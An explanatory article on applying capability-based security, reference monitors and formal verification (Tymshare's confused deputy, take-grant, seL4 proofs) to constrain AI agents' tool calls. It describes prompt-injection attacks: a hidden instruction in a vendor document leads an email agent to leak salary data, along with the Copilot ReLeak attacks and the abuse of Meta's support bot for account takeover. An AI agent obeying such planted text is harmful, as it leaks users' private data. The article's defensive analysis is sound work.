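# Capability-Based Security and Formal Verification for AI Agents' Tool Use

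## How agents use tools, and what it means to guarantee a limit on them

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and acts by calling tools, which are functions that read files, send mail, move money or run code. Capability-based security and formal verification are computer security methods that can limit what these calls do. Under capability-based security, a program can use only the permissions that another party has given it. Formal verification uses a machine-checked mathematical proof to show that a system meets a written specification. Both methods took shape in the 1960s and 1970s, when computers were shared and the worry was a dishonest user or a borrowed program. Researchers now apply them to agents, which are hard to predict and which outsiders can influence by writing text that the agents will read.

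### The agent loop and prompt injection

Suppose an office worker asks an agent to summarise a vendor's document and email the summary to her manager. The model only outputs text, so it cannot open the document or send the email itself. A surrounding program gives it the request and a description of each available tool. The model replies either in ordinary prose or with a tool call, which is a structured request for the program to run a named function with given arguments. The model first requests `read_document` with the name of the vendor's file. The program runs the function, adds the document's text to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model then requests `send_email` with the manager's address and a summary, the program sends the message, and the model ends the loop with a short reply to the user. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*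 (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop in these terms and notes that the application decides whether to execute a requested call. Every call passes through ordinary software before it can affect the world, and that software can block it.

The program labels each message in the conversation with a role, such as user or tool, but joins all the messages into one string before it queries the model. As Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AgentDojo*, language models have no formal way to tell instructions from data. The vendor's document could contain a line in white type telling the model to find the latest message about salaries and send it to an outside address before summarising. The program passes this line to the model with the rest of the document. If the model follows it, it requests a mailbox search and a second `send_email`. The agent is supposed to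 have both tools, and the program runs them with the worker's own access. Private data then leaves the company, although nobody has stolen a password or exploited a software bug.

Prompt injection is text in the data an agent reads that leads it to follow an outsider's instructions. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails written to manipulate AI assistants as well as human readers. In December, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described three related methods, together called ReLeak, for stealing data through Microsoft's assistant. "Zero-click" means that the attack works without the victim doing anything.

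### An untrusted model and a trusted check

Developers train models to resist such text. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, accepts that this training can substantially reduce the number of successful attacks but argues against relying on it alone. It proposes treating the model as an operating system treats an ordinary program, by assuming nothing about its behaviour and enforcing the limits outside it. The same check then blocks the salary email whether an attacker planted the instruction, the model misread the task, or training left the model with aims its developers did not intend. Costa and colleagues observe that models misinterpret users and make needless calls even when all the data is trustworthy.

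The reference monitor checks each requested action against a policy, a rule precise enough for a machine to apply, before the action takes effect. The idea comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson set three requirements: nobody can tamper with the monitor, it runs on every access, and it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. He then assessed a commercial system of the day against them. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own region of memory, but most of the operating system, which acted on users' behalf, ran with that check switched off. Counting the operating system as part of the monitor did not help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to examine in full. The three requirements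 appear almost word for word in a current US federal security control, which CSF Tools' *AC-25* reproduces.

The requirement that the monitor run on every access is called complete mediation, a term from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 survey, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. It is easy to miss. For example, a monitor that inspects every `send_email` call is no longer enough once the agent has a tool for running shell commands, which can also send mail.

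The trusted computing base consists of all the parts that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. For the email agent, these are the operating system, the program that runs the loop, the monitor and the policy itself. The design is attractive because the model stays outside this base. Some products use a second language model to judge the first model's requests, which puts a language model back in the trusted computing base. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects that there is no precise statement of what such a judge will allow, so there is nothing to prove about it, and that an attacker can write text aimed at the judge too. A capable model may also probe the trusted parts for flaws, as a hostile program probes an operating system.

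Saltzer and Schroeder also gave the classic statement of least privilege, which is that a program should run with the smallest set of permissions its job requires. An agent that summarises one document does not need to search a mailbox, and without that tool the hidden instruction has no effect. Their companion principle is to list what is allowed and refuse everything else, rather than list what is forbidden. Their reason, which applies with some force to agents, is that "prevent all unauthorised use" is a negative requirement, and nobody can show that a system meets it without having anticipated every possible threat.

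This is harder for agents than for older software because the job keeps changing. The developer of a phone app knows what the app does and can declare its permissions before anyone installs it. But an agent is given its job in an often vague sentence of English, and may turn out to need other permissions halfway through.

### Lists and capabilities

Systems traditionally record who may do what in two ways. An access-control list is kept with a resource and lists who may use it. A capability is held by the user, and Saltzer and Schroeder define it as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder's right to the object it names. With an access-control list, the company's mail server checks that the worker's agent is listed, then accepts its message to any address. With capabilities, the worker's software could give the agent a reference that permits only a message to her manager. The agent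 then cannot send mail to anyone else, even if it reads an outside address in the vendor's document.

Here, a capability is something a program holds, and even a very skilled model may hold none. AI researchers also use the word in a different sense, for what a model is able to do, as in "dangerous capabilities".

### Rules on calls, on sequences and on information flow

Policies for the email agent differ in how much a checker has to look at.

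The simplest kind of limit is a rule on a single call, such as allowing `send_email` to send only to addresses inside the company. To check this rule, the monitor needs only the call and the current permissions.

A rule on a sequence of calls also depends on what the agent has already done. For example, a rule might forbid the agent from sending mail outside the company once it has opened the payroll folder. Clarkson and Schneider (2009) formalize a similar rule, "no network write after a file read", in *Hyperproperties*. A run of the system is a sequence of states, and it is acceptable if it contains no positions *i* < *j* with a file read at *i* and a network write at *j*.

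This second rule blocks even harmless messages. Once the agent has read a payroll file, it cannot write to the vendor to confirm that the document arrived. The company cares about where the payroll information goes, so it needs an information-flow rule, under which no message to an outsider may depend on the contents of the payroll folder. That rule would allow the confirmation, but it is much harder to check, because a single run does not show whether it holds. For example, the agent might write to the vendor, "Let's meet at three." If it would have written "four" had the payroll file held a different figure, the message reveals part of the secret.

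Information flow is therefore defined by comparing possible runs of a system. The standard definition, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer's noninterference, requires that changing the secret not change what an outsider sees. In Clarkson and Schneider's version, for every run *t* there must be another run *t′* that has no secret inputs and exactly the same public events. They call such requirements hyperproperties because they apply to the whole set of a system's runs, and every information-flow policy they examined was one. Practical systems avoid comparing runs by tracking labels on data, but they block some harmless messages as a result.

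Rules that apply to individual runs can also be divided into safety and liveness properties, a distinction Clarkson and Schneider trace to Leslie Lamport. A safety property requires that something bad never happens. If a run breaks it, the violation occurs at an identifiable moment, such as when the salary email goes out. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for instance that the manager receives the summary. No finite stretch of a run can break a liveness property, because the summary might still arrive. Bowen Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of individual runs is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property. The rules above on single calls and on sequences are both safety properties, and a monitor can enforce them by refusing the offending call, but it cannot make the model finish its work. An agent that does nothing satisfies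 every rule that only forbids actions, so a guarantee means little without some measure of how much useful work the agent still does.

### What a proof establishes

A proof in this field has the form "if the assumptions hold, the model of the system meets the specification", where "model" means a mathematical description, not a language model. The *Glossary* of the Orange Book, the US Defense Department's 1980s criteria for secure computers, gives the usual argument. One defines a secure state, shows that the system starts in one, and shows that every possible step from a secure state leads to another. The rule about company addresses is easy to prove this way. The agent has sent no mail at the start, and at each step the monitor lets a message out only if the address is inside the company, so the agent never sends mail to an outside address, however long it runs. The proof covers every document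 an attacker could write because it doesn't depend on what the language model does.

Testing cannot guarantee such a limit. Anderson harshly criticized the "tiger teams" that the military hired to break into its computers. He argued that if a team failed, the system's security was still unknown.

But the proof covers only what someone wrote down. If the manager's mailbox automatically forwards everything to a private account, the salaries leave the company even though the theorem about addresses still holds. Anderson already asked for two separate steps, a proof that the model is secure and a demonstration that the real system matches it. He also listed the assumptions behind his concept, including correct identification of users, protected communications and working hardware. Agents add another gap, between the formal policy and what the user meant. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*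 treats verifying that the two match as an open research problem, since people state their wishes in terms like "sensitive" and "harmful", whose meaning depends on context.

Clarkson and Schneider show that a secrecy guarantee proved for an abstract design can fail for a refinement, or more detailed version, of it. Other guarantees normally carry over, because a refinement allows only a subset of the same runs. Suppose a system may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Both 0 and 1 are possible whatever the secret is, so the system leaks nothing if secrecy depends only on which outputs are possible. A version that always outputs the secret bit is a legitimate refinement of this system, but it always reveals the secret. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so an agent that reveals the secret nearly every time could still satisfy a definition of secrecy that considers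 only which outputs are possible.

### Two test suites

Proofs don't show whether a system is useful, so researchers also report test scores for most of the systems they have built for agents. Two test suites appear repeatedly in this work.

AgentDojo places an agent in simulated office, Slack, travel and banking software and hides an attacker's instruction in the data it reads. Its first version paired 97 user tasks with attacker goals to make 629 security cases, and *SecOPD* (2026) reports 949 in version 1.2.1, with all the added cases in the office setting. The two main metrics are utility, the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes, and attack success rate, the share of attacked runs in which the attacker's goal is met. Fixed code computes both from the state of the simulated software, because an injection that fools the agent might also fool a language model used as a judge.

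The 2024 results are out of date, since the best agents then solved under 66% of the tasks with no attack present. The suite's stock attack is also dated. *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates new attacks for the same tasks, found that the stock attack succeeded less than 10% of the time against DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a recent model, with no defence. An input filter called PIGuard reduced that attack's success rate to zero, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. Even with the filter, the generated attacks succeeded 8.2% of the time overall and 13.2% in banking, more than the stock attack did against the undefended model. A low success rate for the stock attack is therefore weak evidence that a defence works. Attack success also depends on how the user words the task. On the banking tasks, with an older model and no defence, the generated attacks succeeded 66.7%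 of the time when the user had left the choice of action open and 13.9% when the user had specified everything.

The other suite, τ²-bench (or tau2-bench), has no attacker. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) puts the agent in the role of a customer-service worker with tools, a written company policy to follow and a customer played by another language model. It has 115 retail, 50 airline and 114 telecom tasks. In the telecom tasks, the customer also has tools, such as a switch for airplane mode on a simulated phone. Scoring depends largely on whether the databases end up in the right state. GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the telecom tasks in 2025, while Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, now reports that leading models routinely score above 80% in all three domains. τ²-bench is relevant to work on guarantees because its policies are ordinary company rules in English, the kind that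 someone would have to formalize before a monitor could enforce them.

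## A compiler in the 1970s and a support bot in 2026: the confused deputy

When the email agent sends salaries to an outsider, it uses its own access to benefit someone who has none. A program that misuses its authority this way is called a confused deputy. The term comes from an incident around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Norm Hardy described the incident in a short 1988 paper, *The Confused Deputy*, changing some inessential details.

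### The overwritten billing file

Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded which language features people used, in a statistics file called (SYSX)STAT. So that it could write to this file, the company gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory. That directory also held the billing records, in (SYSX)BILL. One user learned the name of the billing file and entered it as the destination for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open the file for writing, the operating system allowed it because of the license, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

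The operating system checked every request and applied its rules correctly each time:

| File the compiler opens | Who chose the file | Permission that allows it |
|---|---|---|
| A debugging file of the user's own | The user | The user's |
| (SYSX)STAT | The compiler's developers | The compiler's license |
| (SYSX)BILL | The user | The compiler's license |

In the last case, the user chose the file and the compiler used its license to open it. Complete mediation did not help, because nothing in the request showed whose purpose it served.

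Hardy considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output outside the user's directory, but users sometimes have good reason to send it elsewhere. It could refuse names in SYSX, but that directory did not exist when the developers wrote the code, and some users had legitimate access to it. A special rule for (SYSX)BILL would miss the other sensitive files there, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. In Hardy's view, the code was correct until the company granted the license. To notice the problem, someone would have had to check every place where the compiler wrote a file.

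Tymshare then added a system call that let a program state whether it was acting on its own authority or its user's. A request to open the billing file on the user's authority would then fail. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the system also had kinds of authority that had nothing to do with files. Hardy concluded that the design itself was at fault, because the compiler received the name of the file through one mechanism and permission to write to it through another.

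Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), call the compiler's kind of permission ambient authority, meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it. Under ordinary Unix file permissions, for example, a program asks for a file by name, and the request succeeds or fails depending on which user is running the program. An agent whose mail tool logs in as the worker has ambient authority over the whole mailbox.

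### Passing the file instead of its name

Capabilities already existed when the compiler overwrote the billing file. Dennis and Van Horn presented *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* in 1965 and published it in 1966. To stop computations on a shared machine from interfering with each other, they gave each one a list of capabilities, or C-list. Each entry points to an object, such as a segment of memory, and specifies what the computation may do with it, such as read it (R) or read and write it (RW). The computation refers to a segment by its position in the list, so it cannot express a request for a segment that is not in the list.

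Mark Miller, in *Robust Composition* (2006), explains the difference with two Unix commands that both copy a file:

```
cp foo.txt bar.txt
cat < foo.txt > bar.txt
```

The `cp` program receives two names as text and opens the files itself, so it needs permission to open any file the user might name. In the second line, the user's command shell opens the two files and passes the open connections, called file descriptors, to `cat`, which needs no other access to the file system. Unix runs both programs with all of the user's authority, but only `cp` depends on it. Most agent tools resemble `cp`. For example, `send_email` takes an address as text and relies on a login that allows email to any address.

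Miller's object-capability model applies the `cat` style to a whole system. The system consists of objects, which are pieces of code with their own private data, and objects can affect each other only by sending messages along references. A reference identifies an object and also carries the permission and the means to use it. Suppose that the compiler and the billing file are both objects. The compiler can come to hold a reference to the file in four ways:

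- **Initial conditions:** the compiler already held the reference when the system started.
- **Parenthood:** the compiler created the file, which gives it the first reference.
- **Endowment:** a program that already held a reference to the file created the compiler and built the reference into it.
- **Introduction:** a program that holds references to both the compiler and the file sends the compiler a message containing the reference to the file.

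Miller sums this up as "only connectivity begets connectivity". Two groups of objects with no reference between them can never acquire one, so an analyst can follow the existing references to set an upper limit on what a program could ever reach. This works only if objects have no other way to gain references or interact. C++ fails because a program can turn an arbitrary number into a pointer, and ordinary Java fails because unconnected objects can interact through global variables. Either an operating system kernel, as in seL4, or a compiler, as in TACIT, can enforce the rules.

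Under these rules, whoever installs the compiler endows it with a reference to the statistics file, and the user who runs it introduces it to a debugging file by passing another reference. A user who cannot write to the billing file has no reference to it and cannot pass one, so the text "(SYSX)BILL" has no effect. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, shows how to do this on Unix today. A small launcher program with little authority opens the debugging file and passes the compiler the open descriptor under an agreed number, such as 3.

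Hardy reports that systems built this way were usually smaller than equivalent ones based on access lists, because capabilities replaced so many separate mechanisms. He is describing his own product, an operating system called KeyKOS that he helped design. Miller and colleagues claim less, and concede that no security model can prevent people from writing bad programs. A compiler that held several capabilities and tried each until one worked could still overwrite the wrong file. The programmer has to make sure the compiler uses each capability only for the purpose it was granted for.

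### Narrowing and revoking

A plain reference gives its holder full and permanent use of an object, which is often more than a task requires. Dennis and Van Horn's design already partly addressed this with two operations, listed in *Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter of Henry Levy's 1984 history of capability systems. GRANT lets one computation copy a capability to a subordinate with specified access rights, and UNGRANT deletes that copy.

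The object-capability model needs no special operations for this, because a program can put another object in between. Miller calls the basic version a caretaker and credits it to David Redell, who described it in 1974. The worker's software could use one to let the email agent write to the manager, and only until the task ends:

```
def make_sender(mail, address):
    enabled = True
    def send(text):
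        if not enabled:
            raise PermissionError
        mail.send(to=address, body=text)
    def revoke():
        nonlocal enabled
        enabled = False
    return send, revoke
```

The worker's software holds `mail`, which can send email to anyone. It calls `make_sender` with the manager's address, gives `send` to the agent and keeps `revoke`. The agent can choose the text but not the recipient, because `send` has no parameter for an address. After the software calls `revoke`, the agent still holds `send`, but calling it produces an error. If the agent has passed `send` to a second agent, that copy stops working too. The code is in Python for readability, but Python would not enforce the limit, because one piece of Python code can look inside another and pull out `mail`. An object-capability language prevents this.

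If the object behind a caretaker ever returns a direct reference to itself, the holder can bypass the caretaker. Miller's remedy is a membrane, which puts a new caretaker around every reference that passes through it in either direction and can disable all these caretakers together.

Forwarding also makes permissions harder to audit. A list of everyone with permission to use the mail account will omit the agent, because the agent's permission is for the forwarder. Miller therefore distinguishes permission, which is the set of references a program holds, from authority, which is everything the program can cause through them. An auditor can't work out a program's authority without knowing how intermediate objects, such as the forwarder, behave.

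### Revocation and confinement

*Capability Myths Demolished* answers two basic objections that textbooks and research papers raised against capability systems for decades. One was that nobody can revoke a capability. This is literally true, since only the holder can remove it, but Miller and colleagues reply that the owner can hand out a forwarder from the start and disable it later, as described above.

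The other charge was that capabilities cannot confine a program, meaning they cannot stop it from leaking information. Earl Boebert argued this in 1984 with the example of a system that has a secret level and a public level. Programs at the secret level may read public memory but must not write to it. A public program stores its own capability for writing to public memory in that memory. A secret program then reads the capability and uses it to write secrets where anyone can see them.

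Miller and colleagues accept that the attack works against the system Boebert described, but point out that it assumes a program can send a capability wherever it can send data. KeyKOS and most other capability systems keep capabilities separate from data, so a secret program can read public data without obtaining a capability from it, and the attack fails. Boebert's argument holds for systems in which a capability is just a secret string of bits, unless their designers take extra precautions. This matters for agents because the access tokens and login links they handle are often such strings, and a model that has read one can copy it into an email.

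In a mailing-list reply that shares the paper's title, *Capability Myths Demolished*, Frantz (2015) quotes Jerry Leichter, who felt that the paper "cheats a bit" by answering each complaint with an extension to the model. His criticism is weak against the answer on revocation, since a forwarder is an ordinary object that Redell had described almost thirty years before the paper. It is stronger against the answer on confinement, which depends on a property that a system may lack. Miller also limits the confinement claim to programs that a customer starts in an environment the customer controls, and to leaks through the system's official channels.

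The paper also rejects the idea that access lists and capabilities are two ways of storing the same table of who may use what. Such a table shows permissions at one moment, but the two designs differ in how permissions change and in whether a program can name something it may not use. Rajani, Garg and Rezk's *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* proves that the two designs are fundamentally different and gives the first formal definition of a program free of confused-deputy attacks.

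### The Instagram takeovers of 2026

Locked-out users had long complained that they could not reach anyone at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In a letter to the company, state attorneys general wrote that New York's office had received 73 complaints about account takeovers on Meta's platforms in 2019 and 783 in 2023 (National Association of Attorneys General, 2024). In March 2026, Meta announced an AI support assistant to help Facebook and Instagram users with account problems (Tangermann, 2026, *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*).

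Attackers used it to take over other people's Instagram accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that they briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force with pro-Iranian images, and said they had seized short usernames with a high resale value. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, explains the weakness. A user could ask the assistant to email a password reset link. The system should have checked that the address matched the one on file for the account, but because of a bug it sent the link to whatever address the requester supplied. Meta wrote that the assistant itself "functioned as intended" and that the bug was in "a separate code path".

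The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected in total. Meta described its count of affected users as an upper bound in its letter, although *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, published by this week in security, reported it as "at least" 20,225. According to SecurityWeek, Meta counted users who had a password reset through the tool, had no two-factor authentication and had probably been hacked, but some of the logins to those accounts may have come from their real owners.

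Accounts also differ on the dates. The Maine listing gives 17 April as the start of the breach and 31 May as the day Meta discovered it. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* dates the first mentions of the method on Telegram to late March and an emergency fix to 29 May, two days before the official discovery. The Decoder also says the attackers bypassed two-factor authentication entirely, but Meta says they could log in only to accounts without it. According to Krebs on Security, the hackers who published the method said the same as Meta, so The Decoder is probably wrong on this point.

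Meta disabled the assistant and cancelled all the reset links it had issued through the faulty path. The company also forced the affected accounts through a security check, began reviewing similar recovery systems, and promised to fix the address check before relaunching the tool.

### How far the comparison goes

The Decoder repeats a security blog's description of the incident as a textbook confused deputy, and much of that description fits. The attacker supplied a username and an email address, and Meta's system supplied the authority to reset the password. But Meta had left out a check it meant to include, whereas Tymshare's checks all worked as designed.

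The attackers were the assistant's users, and they asked it for something it was built to provide. They did not hide instructions in data it was reading for somebody else, so The Decoder's description of the incident as prompt injection at its core is doubtful. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, thought the incident hardly qualified as prompt injection and blamed Meta for giving a chatbot the power to complete the whole recovery process. If Meta's account is right, a model more resistant to manipulation would not necessarily have refused, since sending a reset link was one of the assistant's normal functions.

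For users who are already logged in, capabilities would have prevented the misuse. The login system could give the assistant a capability only for that user's account. Another person's username would then give the assistant no access to that person's account, just as the name of the billing file gives the reworked compiler no access to the file.

But account recovery exists for people who cannot log in. Tymshare's user could pass the compiler a reference to one of their own files, whereas a locked-out user has no reference to pass. Some part of Meta's system must therefore hold authority over every account and decide, on other evidence, who gets access to which one. In Miller's terms, this part makes the introduction, and the object-capability model has no rule for when an introduction is justified.

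Narrowing would still help. Meta could give the assistant a reset function that takes only a username and always sends the link to the address on file, just as `send` above can reach only the manager. An attacker could then trigger unwanted emails but not receive them. This limit would have blocked the reported method even with the address check missing, because the attacker could not have supplied an address. It would also shut out people who have lost access to their old email account, who may be the ones who need help most.

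For them, someone has to judge identity another way, and every method can fail. The Decoder relays a report that some attackers got past Meta's automated identity check with AI-generated video of the account's owner. Krebs on Security quotes threat researcher Ian Goldin, who notes that people can trick human support staff too. Capabilities can reduce the damage from a wrong decision. For example, Meta could grant recovered access through a forwarder for the first few days, alert the old address and cut off the new holder if the owner objects.

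### Deputies that stay confusable

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has argued that language models make the confused deputy problem worse in general. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post, NCSC technical director David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent SQL injection completely by sending the command and the form's contents separately, so that the database never treats the contents as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. He suggests that a language model may be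 the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

Hardy's solution is weaker when the deputy is a language model. The reworked compiler is safe partly because its programmer wrote code that sends statistics to one reference and debugging output to the other. Nobody writes such code for a language model. If the email agent holds a reference for reading the payroll folder and another for writing to the vendor, a hidden instruction in the vendor's document can lead it to read the payroll data and send it to the vendor. Both calls are within its permissions. Capabilities stop the agent from reaching anything it has not been given, but not from combining what it has in a harmful way. Choosing which references to give the agent therefore matters more than it did for the compiler.

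David C recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do, and passes on a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An agent that has opened the vendor's document could then do only what the vendor may do, so it could not read payroll files. It also could not email the summary to the manager unless the vendor may write to her. In Meta's case, the party is an unidentified visitor with no rights over any account. An assistant that followed the rule could explain the recovery process and collect evidence, but a component outside the model would have to examine the evidence and issue the reset link.

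## seL4: proving that a capability system keeps its promises

An agent that holds few capabilities is safe only as long as it cannot acquire more. The email agent may start with a single reference that reaches the manager, but programs pass permissions to one another, and a series of harmless-looking transfers might let it read the payroll folder. Can any sequence of allowed steps, starting from the permissions that programs hold now, give a right to a party that should not have it?

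### No method works for every system

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, turned this into a mathematical question. Their model records permissions in a table called the access matrix. It has a row for each subject, typically a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Subjects count as objects too. Each cell holds a set of rights, such as "read" or "own", and programs can change the table only through a fixed list of commands. A command tests whether certain rights are present and, if they all are, adds or deletes rights or creates or destroys subjects and objects. For example, a system might let the owner of a file share it:

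```
command share_read(giver, receiver, file):
    if "own" is in cell(giver, file):
        add "read" to cell(receiver, file)
```

A starting table is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can add that right to a cell that lacked it. The analyst first removes trusted subjects from the table. Otherwise nearly every system would count as unsafe, because owners can share their files.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide safety for every system. Their proof uses permissions to simulate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each subject stands for one cell of the tape and owns the next subject, which puts the cells in order. A subject's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell and, if the machine is currently reading that cell, the machine's state. Each rule of the machine becomes a command that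 replaces the old symbol and state with the new ones. If the machine needs more tape, a command creates another subject. The right that represents the machine's final state then leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state, and no algorithm can predict this for all Turing machines.

The result does not rule out proving that a particular system is safe, and Harrison and colleagues told people working on operating system verification not to be discouraged. The question becomes decidable if every command performs only one operation, but then a program can't create a file and become its owner in a single step. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected an error in the 1976 proof about how much computation this case requires. The question is also decidable if no command can create anything, though the computation can be impractically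 long.

### The take-grant model

A more useful restriction appeared in the same year. According to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in which the time needed to decide safety grows in proportion to the system's size. In their take-grant model, permissions are labelled arrows from the holder to the thing it may use. Besides ordinary rights such as "read", a program can hold a "take" right over another party, which lets it copy any right that party holds, or a "grant" right, which lets it give that party a copy of any right the program holds. Programs can also create new objects, with any rights over them, and give up rights they hold.

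Suppose an office has three programs and these permissions:

```
payroll program  --read-->  payroll folder
payroll program  --take-->  email agent
calendar program --read-->  calendar
```

The payroll program can take rights from the email agent, perhaps to open attachments that the agent receives. Rights seem to move only away from the agent, which holds none over the payroll program or the folder. But the agent can still end up with permission to read the payroll folder:

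1. The agent creates a shared folder and holds take and grant rights over it. In this model, a folder can store rights as well as files.
2. The payroll program uses its take right over the agent to copy the agent's grant right over the shared folder.
3. The payroll program grants the shared folder its own right to read the payroll folder.
4. The agent takes that right from the shared folder.

The payroll program has to cooperate in the second and third steps. The model assumes that any program may do anything its rights allow, which is sensible if the payroll program is itself a language model that hidden text can influence.

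A right can pass between programs exactly when a chain of take and grant arrows connects them. The direction of the arrows matters only when the chain runs through passive objects such as files. The calendar program has no take or grant arrow to or from the others, so it can never read the payroll folder, however many objects the other two create. A simple search through the graph can check this, and it is just as fast when chains include passive objects.

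The problem is decidable here because the rules are fixed. Miller's rule that only connectivity begets connectivity is a similar restriction. Harrison and colleagues, by contrast, let a designer write any commands in their format, including commands that simulate a computer. But the decidability result applies only to a diagram, and a real operating system might contain a bug that grants rights the rules forbid.

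### From EROS to seL4

In 2000, Jonathan Shapiro and Sam Weber published an early proof about a real capability system, EROS, an operating system whose design followed KeyKOS. Before starting an untrusted program, EROS could inspect the capabilities the program would begin with. Shapiro and Weber proved that a program that passed this inspection could send information out only through channels its user had authorised. Boebert had argued that capability systems could not provide this confinement. The proof covered a mathematical model of EROS but not its code.

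The proofs for seL4, a microkernel, cover its code. A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware. A microkernel leaves almost everything else, including file systems and device drivers, to ordinary programs that it keeps isolated from one another. In *seL4*, Heiser (2026), one of the kernel's creators, gives its current size as 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions for a mainstream operating system.

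A program on seL4 needs a capability to use a piece of memory or a channel to another program. The kernel keeps capabilities in their own objects, separate from the memory where programs store data, so a program cannot use Boebert's trick of reading a capability out of shared memory.

When the system starts, the kernel gives one initial program the capabilities for all the free memory. If this program wants to connect the email agent to a mail service, it hands some memory back to the kernel, which turns it into a channel and returns a capability for it. The program can then derive another capability with the same or fewer rights and pass it to the agent. If the program later revokes the capability, the agent loses access. The caretaker in the previous section needed extra code for revocation, which seL4 provides as a basic operation.

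Heiser also writes that seL4 is not prone to confused deputy attacks because it has no ambient authority. This is true of attacks like the one on Tymshare's compiler, but a hidden instruction can still lead an agent to misuse a capability it holds.

### What the theorems state

The central theorem is functional correctness. The researchers wrote an abstract specification of how the kernel should respond to every request, and proved that the C code refines it, meaning that the code never behaves in a way the specification does not allow. No program can crash the kernel or make it write past the end of an array, because the specification permits neither. The researchers used Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks every step by machine. Users can mark an unproved step with the word "sorry", and according to seL4's project history, the researchers removed the last "sorry" on 29 July 2009, completing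 the proof.

This proof assumed that the compiler translated the C code correctly. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* reports that further proofs removed the assumption on 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V processors by showing that the compiled program matches the C code.

A kernel can correctly implement a bad specification. Trustworthy Systems warns in *The Proof* that proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". The researchers therefore also proved security properties of the specification. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes how the proofs fit together.

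The integrity theorem concerns changes to data. It starts from a written policy stating which programs may affect which others. If the programs' initial capabilities fit the policy, the kernel will never let a program modify data against the policy or acquire authority beyond it. This answers the question about leaking rights for one real system. The theorem holds only if the policy gives programs that distrust each other no channel for passing capabilities, a condition that the take-grant example helps to explain.

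Under the confidentiality theorem, if the policy allows no flow of information from the payroll program to the email agent, then nothing the agent can observe through the kernel depends on the payroll data. This is a form of noninterference, which a refinement can break, as in the earlier example of a program that always outputs the secret bit. The researchers prevented this by rewriting the specification so that it no longer left such choices open. Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains and extends the proofs, completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors in August.

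All these theorems depend on assumptions:

- **Hardware:** The processor must behave as its specification describes. An attacker who can flip bits in memory, for example by accessing neighbouring cells very rapidly (an attack called Rowhammer), can defeat the proof.
- **Boot code:** The code that starts the kernel must be correct, as must a small amount of assembly code.
- **Configuration:** The proofs cover a kernel running on a single processor core, and the initial capabilities must match the policy.
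- **Timing:** Processor specifications do not state how long each instruction takes, so the proofs cannot rule out timing channels. One program might, for example, infer something about another's secret from how quickly its own memory accesses finish.

Even the timing the kernel controls could leak information. If the payroll program could run longer when it had more data to process, the email agent might notice the delay. The information-flow proof therefore required developers to give each group of programs fixed time slots for as long as the system ran. In June 2026, Proofcraft delivered a verified version that can switch between several schedules, such as one for starting up and one for normal operation.

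### What the proofs cost

Published figures for the effort differ because they include different work. Heiser gives 11 person-years for the functional correctness proof, excluding the reusable tools the team had to develop. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) repeats the usual figure of about 20 person-years, which includes those tools. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, puts the total at about 25 person-years, including the kernel's design, documentation and code. The resulting proof was 200,000 lines long and covered 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. According to Heiser, the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification twice as long takes about four times the work.

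Language models are now reducing the effort such proofs require. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that these models are unusually well suited to writing proofs, because a small proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. Nobody has to trust the model, and the same is true of an agent whose tool calls all pass through a sound reference monitor.

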